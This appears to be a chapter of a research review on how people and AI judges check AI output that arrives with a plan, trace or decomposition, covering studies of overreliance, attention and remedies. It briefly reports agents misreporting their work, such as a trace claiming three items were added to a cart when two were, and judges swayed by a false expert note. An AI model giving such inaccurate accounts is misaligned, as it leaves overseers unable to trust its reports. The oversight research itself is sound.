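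The types of error depend on what the decomposition is for. Hu and colleagues compared FActScore, which is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, with VeriScore, which is designed to produce only verifiable ones. FActScore made many more over-decomposition errors, while VeriScore tended to omit context. For example, a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter aircraft ended by stating that the aircraft's success would depend on its performance in combat and on whether it met the Russian military's needs. VeriScore dropped the sentence. FActScore kept it but produced subclaims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", without naming the aircraft or explaining what the factor affects. GPT-4o counted these errors at scale, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the types of error are what each method's aim would suggest.

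Splitting a claim can still be worthwhile if the parts are sufficiently easier to judge. Hu and colleagues express the trade-off with a simple model. Let A(whole) and A(part) be the verifier's accuracy on the original text and on its simpler parts. Let e be the error from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error from splitting the text and searching for each part. Splitting then improves accuracy if

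A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak verifier's accuracy is 55% on whole texts and 70% on parts, its overall accuracy rises from about 52% to 60%. If a strong verifier's accuracy is 80% on whole texts and only 85% on parts, its overall accuracy falls from 76% to 72%.

Their results broadly follow this pattern. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's subclaims raised the balanced accuracy of a weak fact-checking model from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.) This resembles expertise reversal, but these verifiers were models, and accumulated errors explain the stronger model's loss without invoking working memory.

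The best number of parts also depended on the length of the text. For single sentences, F1, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two subclaims but fell back to 0.68 with nine, so a very detailed breakdown can undo the benefit of a moderate one.

Bad splits clearly cause some of the damage. When a model reviewed and corrected FActScore's subclaims for one set of AI-written answers, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. The same verifier had scored 65.3% on the unsplit text, so the repair reversed a large loss but improved only slightly on not splitting. On a set of political claims, the same kind of repair added only half a point.

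### Model judges and deleted steps

People often miss gaps, so it would help if an AI judge could check the structure for them. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether four fairly small models could tell when a solution to a school maths problem lacked a required step. The models judged whether the answer followed in three versions of 150 solutions: complete, with a step deleted, and with an invented supporting fact.

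The models passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The 99% figure means little because that model passed nearly everything. But the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, did reject some flawed solutions, though rarely those with a missing step. It rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact and only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

Madiraju points out that passing these solutions may be reasonable. If the step "the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches" is missing from the bathroom calculation and the next line multiplies 60 by 120, a reader can easily work out where 120 came from. The judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. The high pass rates therefore show that the judges were insensitive to missing steps, but not that they accepted invalid reasoning. The experiment also included no solutions with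 known arithmetic errors for comparison, and much more capable models are now available.

The difference between the two kinds of flaw still has a plausible explanation that would also apply to people. A judge can spot an invented fact by comparing one sentence with the problem, but has to reconstruct the intended solution to notice that a step is missing.

A gap may become even harder to notice once an assumption fills it. In another part of the study, models answered maths problems whose questions included an unsupported premise. Asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model calculated $42 without comment. All four models objected to useful premises like this one less often than to useless ones, by 8 to 30 percentage points.

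Accepting the price is reasonable if the person asking has the right to set it, and nobody had told the models to reject such premises. In an AI-written plan, however, the same kind of premise could be the AI's guess. For example, if a step assumes that every blank rainfall reading means zero, the verifier sees a number instead of the blank that might have prompted a question.

### A break-even rule

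The break-even calculation for novice and expert verifiers also gives a threshold for p, the share of wrong outputs that contain step errors rather than structural ones. If a decomposition raises the catch rate for step errors by g and lowers it for structural errors by l, it helps overall when

p > l / (g + l).

Like the earlier calculation, this rule is an illustration, not a finding.

If g is 0.12 and l is 0.20, the threshold is 0.20/0.32 = 0.625. If 80 out of 100 wrong outputs have step errors and the other 20 have structural errors, the verifier catches on average 9.6 more step errors and 4 fewer structural errors, a net gain of 5.6. If only 50 have step errors, the verifier catches on average 6 more step errors and 10 fewer structural errors, a net loss of 4.

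No experiment has measured both g and l in people checking AI output. The value of l is especially uncertain because measuring it requires a group that sees the same structural errors without a decomposition. It could be negative if a visible plan makes some gaps easier to spot, as it did for the participant who noticed the unknown genres. The decomposition would then help whatever the mix of errors, as long as it didn't also make step errors harder to catch.

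The rule also gives all errors equal weight and leaves out false alarms. If a structural error is twice as bad as a step error, the threshold becomes 2l/(g + 2l), or about 0.77 with the same numbers. If the decomposition leads people to reject more correct work, as He and colleagues found when people judged every part of a claim, the benefit has to be larger still.

The value of p can also change while the decomposition and the verifier stay the same. Suppose an AI system starts with 80 step errors and 20 structural errors, then tests each step of its own work and fixes 70 of the step errors. Only 30 wrong outputs remain, but p has fallen from 0.8 to 0.33. With the same g and l, the decomposition led the verifier to catch 5.6 more errors before the system tested its steps, and leads it to catch 2.8 fewer afterward.

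## How a plausible plan lowers scrutiny and steers attention

A decomposition could lower a verifier's catch rate in two ways. The verifier may take a sensible-looking plan as evidence that the result is correct, and so check less. Or the verifier may check just as hard, but focus mostly on the steps the plan emphasizes. Paying people to try harder might solve the first problem, but it would do little about the second if they spent the extra effort on the same steps.

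### A reasonable process as evidence of a correct answer

It makes sense to trust an answer more when the process behind it looks sensible, but how much more depends on how often wrong answers also come with a sensible-looking process. Suppose 70% of an AI agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of those. If it also looks sensible for 20% of the wrong answers, then an answer with a sensible-looking process has a 92% chance of being right. If it looks sensible for 80% of the wrong answers, that chance is only 73%. These figures are made up, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, because language models can write a tidy plan for almost anything.

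*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user. The agent produces a trace containing its plan, its actions and summaries of those actions, along with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

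In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to find how much a family with two young children would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. The plan is easy to get right, because it only involves looking up both sets of prices, multiplying the daily total by four and subtracting. But 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct saving. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. In another task, the agent recorded that it had added three items to a shopping cart when the cart contained only two of them, and the participant believed the record.

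The estimated price is a step error, since the plan correctly includes finding the price. A decomposition is supposed to make step errors easier to catch, but it can do so only if the verifier looks inside the steps. A verifier who reads only the headings and finds them sensible has some evidence that the plan's structure is sound, but none that the agent carried out the plan.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A citation summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, whether it met each one, and the assumptions the agent had made.

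| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One thought they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another wrote that there was evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". That offers little protection if the plan omits a criterion that the verifier also can't think of.

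The flowchart puts the most emphasis on the process, so its low catch rate fits these comments. But each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's errors may have been harder to find. The percentages also come from only 23 judgements of wrong answers per summary, and the gap between the flowchart and the specification is six judgements. People who used the specification also spent longer and went back to the full trace more often, partly because they found it hard to relate the specification to what the agent had done. That extra checking, rather than the specification itself, might explain their better results.

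Seeing the process did help some people. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. Another looked more closely whenever the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken. Both compared the agent's process with their own, as research on expertise suggests knowledgeable verifiers do.

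### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and the agent now used GPT-5.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% against 73% (g = 0.18). But when participants missed an error, they were more confident in their mistake with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 (g = 0.85).

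The published averages are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of judgements of each kind.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate didn't change, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, and an organisation could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

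Each condition had only 11 missed errors. The margin of error for the speed gain includes zero, and the margin for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They built the specifications by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as done, even if the agent had not done it. As a result, people saw a list of sensible requirements, all apparently met, next to a wrong answer. This choice was realistic because an automatic system could easily make the same mistake.

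### Does taking part in the plan make people more careful?

People might look harder at a plan if they had to edit it or approve each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and a GPT-3.5 agent that planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed.

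The clearest flaw was in the plan for a currency task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out a transaction. No run with the unedited plan succeeded. This error is structural because the plan divides the task incorrectly, even though it seems to cover everything.

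The tutorial explained the one-action rule, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10% to 13% of runs succeeded when people could edit the plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit it, 89% and 80% of participants trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, the share who trusted a plan averaged about 87% for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants because some of the flaws were mild. The agent completed one of the flawed plans correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting that plan was usually the right decision. The flawed currency plan is better evidence because it never worked.

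Taking part did not make people's trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but damaged plans that were already correct. In an alarm-setting task, runs succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time with plans that people could edit. One participant "mostly left the default plans" because they looked fine.

In the task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people approved each action, success rose from about 5% to about 22%. Most runs still failed, even though people could find this step error by comparing the itinerary with the task. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time when fully automatic and 56% of the time when people were involved at both stages. Involvement mainly made people work harder and feel less confident.

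He et al. think the plausible, well-organised plans misled people. That is a reasonable guess, but every participant saw a plan, so the study can't show that they would have been more suspicious without one. They may just have trusted the agent. The trace studies have the same limitation, and the reasons people gave in them could be justifications they thought of afterwards.

The fact-checking experiment with three-part claims did include a group that saw only the AI's verdict, and that group rejected more of the AI's wrong advice than people who also saw its steps. The experiment used few claims, but it is better evidence that visible steps can lower scrutiny.

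### When a supplied list decides where people look

In the third trace study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. They had put their effort into the parts that were easiest to check, so missing the error doesn't necessarily mean they were complacent.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) looked for a similar effect in 29 developers who reviewed small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted issues, ranging from bugs to misleading documentation. The developers worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that they believed was also automatic but that listed every planted issue. A code review gives the reader a list of places to look, though it isn't a decomposition of the program.

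GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers who started from them found a median of 50%, exactly the same as the developers who worked alone. If people had searched as well as they would have alone, and the issues they found had been unrelated to those GPT-4 found, they should have reached roughly

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%.

GPT-4's review may have drawn people's attention away from the issues it missed. Or GPT-4 may have found only issues that people would have found anyway, which could explain the result even if nobody searched less. Both explanations could be partly true.

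Tufano and colleagues favour the attention explanation because developers who were given GPT-4's reviews commented on fewer different lines in total (371) than those who worked alone (484). But everyone who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help received the same review, and they kept 89% of the issues it raised, so much of the overlap in where they commented was automatic. Counting only the lines where developers added comments of their own would have been a fairer test.

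The number of issues per review gives a rough version of that test. Developers who worked alone reported 7.7 issues on average. Those with GPT-4's reviews reported 11.8, but 7.1 of these came from GPT-4, so they added only about 4.7 of their own. Part of the drop in developers' own issues is harmless, since nobody needs to report an issue that is already on the list. Two outside developers also rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones, with averages of 1.6 and 2.2 on a three-point scale. The planted issues that GPT-4 missed included a bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

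Starting from a review didn't save developers time, even when it listed every planted issue, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. It didn't make them more confident either. This looks more like people spending a normal amount of effort on somebody else's list than the effect of a plausible process, which should make people faster or more confident. However, the estimate is imprecise enough that GPT-4's reviews could have halved the odds of finding a planted issue or nearly doubled them.

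Some evidence also counts against the attention explanation. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which a review comment about one bug reminded developers to look for a kind of bug they don't usually consider. The researchers had expected the comment to make developers overlook other kinds of bug, but it didn't. However, nine comments, the typical number in GPT-4's reviews, may leave less time for other checks than one does.

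### The order of the parts

A list also orders its parts, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 proposed code changes from 138 Java projects on GitHub, which sorts files alphabetically. Files later in the list received fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the size of each change, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests.

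The researchers then asked 106 people to review a change with five files. They put one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

One bug was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2. When the file with this bug came first, 61% of reviewers found the bug, compared with 36% when the file came last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement that doubled the shipping cost for British customers. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

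Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected one bug and not the other. The results don't really establish that, because the second effect goes in the same direction and the two effects don't differ reliably. If the difference is real, it may be because finding the discount bug requires comparing the code with its documentation, while an experienced programmer can spot a missing "break" in the code alone. Comparisons like that may suffer first when people get tired.

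Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but about three quarters of them believed that a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Verifiers are therefore unlikely to correct for the order of a plan without help. This experiment involved no AI and only five short files. The effect could be larger in a plan with 20 steps.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

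People can also look for evidence in the right places and still misjudge it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell when a model was wrong about contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four two-choice questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still lower than if they had always accepted the model's first answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't reliably improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model's first answer was wrong. If that result holds up, people are misled partly because they usually see a case for only one answer.

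The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions in which GPT-4 decomposed the task of checking its own answer. For a Lojban translation about crying at a funeral, the list gave high priority to the exact meanings of two verbs and lower priority to the grammar.

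The list of questions didn't help: people who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved each person about 16 hours. People with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without it when the answer was right, but just as much when it was wrong, so the list made them more doubtful only of correct answers. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked.

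In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe.

Some of that increase could be reasonable, because most of the claims behind a wrong answer may be true. Suppose a wrong answer rests on six claims, one of them false, and a right answer rests on six true ones. A verifier who checks three claims at random will miss the false one half the time. Finding three true claims should raise the verifier's confidence from 75% to about 86%. But the other half of verifiers should find the false claim and lose nearly all their confidence, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. It rose, so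 people must often have failed to find the contradicting evidence, or to recognise or accept it. In surgery and contract law, failing to recognise the evidence is about as plausible an explanation as bias. To separate the two, a large enough comparison group would have to do the same research before learning the model's answer.

Model judges have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four model judges tools for inspecting an agent's work, along with a false note about an expert's earlier verdict. The note led the judges to overturn up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. When it misled either of the two Claude judges, that judge had usually investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before reversing it.

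### Is any of this anchoring on a structure?

To test whether people anchor on a structure, researchers could keep the wrong output the same, change only the structure, and check whether people miss different errors. For example, three groups could check the rainfall program that doesn't skip negative numbers. One group would see the incomplete list of four subgoals, another the complete list of six, and the third no subgoals.

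If people simply trust AI output, all three groups should accept the program about equally often. If a plausible process lowers scrutiny, both groups with subgoals should accept it more often than the group without subgoals. If the structure steers attention, the group with four subgoals should accept it more often, but the group with six should accept it less often, because no code would match the subgoal "ignore negative numbers".

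None of these studies had that design. The table gives the interpretation that each one supports best.

| Study | Participants | AI model | What differed between groups | Best-supported interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 per study | GPT-4o, then GPT-5, in the two comparisons | Format of the summary or trace | Overreliance, with a reasonable process as the stated reason |
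| He and colleagues (agent plans) | 248 | GPT-3.5 | Whether people could edit plans or approve actions | General overreliance |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 | GPT-4 | No review, an AI review or a complete one | Misplaced attention, though overlap could explain it |
| Fregnan and colleagues | 106 | None | Order of the files | Misplaced attention |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 and 106 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Arguments for both answers, or a list of checking questions | Overreliance on an answer, possibly through confirmation bias |

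The fault-tree experiments come closest to testing the effect of structure, because changing the list changed people's answers, but those people were estimating causes rather than checking work. The file-order experiment is the cleanest evidence about attention, since the bugs were identical and only their positions changed. It shows that people neglect the end of a list, but it doesn't show whether they also neglect what the list leaves out.

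Most of the models are also several years old. If newer agents produce a sensible-looking trace for nearly every answer, right or wrong, the trace's appearance will help verifiers find mistakes even less.

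## Ways to use a decomposition without being bound by it

The table lists six ways a verifier can use an AI's decomposition and still look beyond it. Researchers have tested only some of them on people checking AI output. The case for the others comes from research on teaching, judgement or decision-making.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main target | Tested on checking? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
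| Asking what the plan assumes | What the verifier looks for | Structural errors | Yes, once | A short extra task |
| Writing one's own breakdown first | What the verifier thinks of first | Structural errors | No | Time |
| Adding branches | The list of parts | Missing parts | No | Unnecessary parts |
| Showing evidence instead of a verdict | What the AI displays | Overreliance | Yes | Slower checks |
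| Comparing independent decompositions | The number of structures | Structural errors | Only in related forms | Much more reading |
| Fading detail | The amount of guidance | Unhelpful guidance for experts | Partly | Judging when to fade |

### Asking what the plan assumes

A cognitive forcing function is a task that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them with AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. For each of five writing tasks, 214 online participants reviewed a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a planted error.

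| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | A missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant steps |

The draft always followed the plan, including its errors, so a participant who only checked whether the draft carried out each step would have found nothing wrong.

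Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. The next stage depended on their group:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** They picked at least one step and identified what the AI had assumed there, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- **What-if (50 people):** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
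- **Control (60 people):** They clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

| Measure | Highest | Lowest | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output accepted | What-if | Assumptions | What-if against assumptions (p = 0.008) |
| Correct output rejected | Control | Assumptions | None |
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions against what-if (p = 0.04) |
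| Readiness rating changed | Assumptions | Control | Assumptions against control and against what-if (both p = 0.03) |
| Mental effort of the questions | Both and what-if | Assumptions | Both against assumptions (p = 0.01) |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Both | Assumptions and what-if | Both against assumptions (p = 0.0001) and against what-if (p = 0.01) |

Overall cognitive load didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39), so the assumptions question seems to require little extra mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit.

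Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. It clearly did better than the what-if question, but not significantly better than no question. The what-if question could have slightly increased overreliance, which would explain part of the gap. The effect size for overreliance (V = 0.19) corresponds to a gap of at most 19 percentage points. The p-value is probably also too low, because the test treated each person's three judgements of faulty output as coming from three different people.

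A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, exactly reverses the main result. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions question, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control and 58% for the what-if question. The researchers probably coded accuracy backwards, since tasks with errors also look easier in this analysis but harder in the main one. If so, these figures are error rates, and the assumptions question looks much better than the control. But the paper gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it doesn't settle whether the question helps.

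People's preferences are also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if question more helpful, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the assumptions question. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. The more reliable finding is that people rated the combination most helpful, although it didn't improve their judgement.

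The interviews suggest how the assumptions question might work. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When the question came up, they went back to a step in the plan and realised the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material.

The same question would work well on the rainfall program. The "sum" step adds every number to the total, which assumes that every number is a valid reading, and anyone who rereads the problem will see that this is false. Asking what would happen if that step failed shows only that the average would be wrong. However, GPT-4o wrote the options for the assumptions question, and a model may leave out an assumption it failed to detect, so verifiers should probably write their own answer before reading the options.

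### Writing one's own breakdown and adding branches

A verifier who lists the parts of a solution before seeing the AI's plan can then compare the plan with that list. The evidence for doing this is indirect, since it comes from studies of decisions and of learning. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study of novice programmers in which the best way to keep learners engaged was to have them reason through a solution step by step before they saw the AI's code.

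Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's decomposition may not be enough to keep verifiers from being misled by it. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, everyone made their own judgement first, but people who then saw the AI's steps often gave up correct answers. Writing down a list of the problem's parts first might work better than writing down only an answer, because verifiers can then look for each part in the AI's plan.

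The method fails when the verifier's breakdown has the same gap as the AI's. That could often happen with special cases, which many of the Finnish students got wrong in their own rainfall programs. Writing a breakdown also takes time, and some novices would write a poor one.

Verifiers who have already seen the AI's plan can still try to add branches to it. Russo and Kolzow found that people underestimate missing causes largely because those causes don't come to mind, and a deliberate search addresses that problem directly. A verifier who finds one missing branch should keep looking, because the list may still be incomplete. In the car study, a student who thought of the missing starting system would still have had to think of ignition and mischief.

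A button for editing the plan probably won't prompt verifiers to look for cases the plan doesn't cover. In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, it rarely led people to fix the flawed currency plan. It would be better to ask verifiers for such a case, and then to check that the original problem requires a new branch to handle it.

### Evidence or a verdict

Another way to protect a verifier's judgement is to show the evidence the AI found without its conclusions. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Nine groups each saw parts of this output displayed in a different way, and a tenth group got no help. Each group had about 72 people.

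The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. In an earlier round, unaided people had done better on these than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). The table shows how some of the displays affected accuracy in the main experiment.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
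| Quotes, claims, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Significantly better than no help | Significantly worse than no help |
| Overall verdict only | Significantly better than no help | No significant change |

Search results and quotes were the only display that significantly improved accuracy overall, to 73.3%. The verdict alone also helped when the AI was right, and the slight drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong wasn't statistically significant. Jain and colleagues' description of search results and quotes as the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong is therefore a little too strong.

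The list of claims appeared only alongside the AI's reasoning, so the most successful display left out the AI's decomposition as well as its verdict. The experiment can't show whether the list itself did any harm. People can also split a single sentence into claims without much help, which they can't easily do with a long program.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Their 162 participants checked 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI explanation that took a position on whether the answer was right.

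With that share, the catch rate follows from the overall accuracy C and the share of answers that people accepted, A:

catch rate = (C − A + 0.3)/0.6.

The last two columns of the table are estimates based on this.

| What people saw | Average time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
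| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but people with the AI explanation were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups, and they were just as confident. If an organisation measured only speed and accuracy, the explanation would seem worthwhile.

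The experiment put AI explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage, however. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI that tried to find errors would probably mislead people less.

The system chose the three paragraphs for their similarity to the AI's answer, so they may omit the same information the answer does. On answers that required a list or a summary, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the three paragraphs wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08). A verifier looking for missing parts should therefore have the whole source, or at least passages that someone selected without using the AI's answer.

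### Comparing independent decompositions

Two decompositions can expose a gap if one includes a part that the other lacks. Suppose each omits an essential part with probability u, and the correlation between their omissions is r. The chance that both omit it is

u² + ru(1 − u).

If one decomposition has a 30% chance of missing a given issue (u = 0.3), adding a second reduces the chance that both miss it to 9% if their gaps are independent, but only to 19.5% if their gaps have a correlation of r = 0.5. Two decompositions from the same model are likely to have correlated gaps, so it would be better to use different models, or a person and a model.

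Jain and colleagues came close to testing this by showing one of their ten groups two full versions of the fact-checker's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This removed the overreliance seen with a single version, but people were no more accurate than without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored much of the text, which was twice as long as the next longest display. The two versions also weren't independent attempts, because the system wrote them to reach opposite conclusions.

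Alternatives may be more useful when they are short. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers call this overreliance, but people did no worse than they would have alone. AI help with subtasks made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong.

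Nobody in these experiments compared two neutral decompositions of the same problem. Anyone who tests this should probably highlight where the two differ instead of presenting both in full. Zhu and colleagues found that pointing out where solutions disagreed helped judges, though most of their judges were models.

### Fading detail as expertise grows

Because of expertise reversal, a display that helps a new verifier may hinder them once they have more experience. Teachers deal with this by fading, which means removing guidance as the learner improves. Nückles and colleagues did this successfully with their journal prompts.

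Jain and colleagues have some evidence that this applies to checking. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotes no longer helped on the sentences where the AI had low confidence, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate than no help. Practice is a plausible explanation, but the mix of participants may also have changed between rounds. Nobody gradually withdrew help from individual people, so the benefit of doing so is still inferred from teaching.

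It is also unclear which details to remove first. In *The Forest for the Trees*, Szőcs, Zhou and Wu compared high-level and low-level advice in a game where 97 people chose colours for eight squares inside four rectangles. Each rectangle's colour depended on whether its two squares matched, and the score depended on the colours of both squares and rectangles. High-level advice gave the colours of all four rectangles, and low-level advice gave the complete colours of two. Both kinds narrowed 256 possible combinations to 16, but people's scores rose more with the high-level advice, and people improved on that advice more.

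This suggests leaving the main parts of a plan visible and hiding the details until the verifier asks for them. But the game involved making choices, not finding errors. A verifier who never opens the details will miss errors in individual steps, as several people did when an agent estimated the price of an aquarium ticket.

### Tools for reviewing long agent runs

When an agent works for an hour or more, it may make dozens of decisions unobserved before its user returns. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace that draws such a run as a tree. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded.

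Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat interface. The runs took 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. The chat interface contained the same record of rejected options, but only as text. Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for chat. Their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with chat.

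These are ratings of how well people felt they understood a run. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether people verified more accurately, and earlier studies found that people can rate checking as easier without catching more errors. One encouraging anecdote comes from a week in which six participants used Atlas for their own work. One participant had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

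A tree of rejected options can also reveal some structural errors, such as a good approach that the agent dismissed too early. But it can't include an option the agent never considered. If a coding agent never thought about negative rainfall readings, the tree would have no branch for them.

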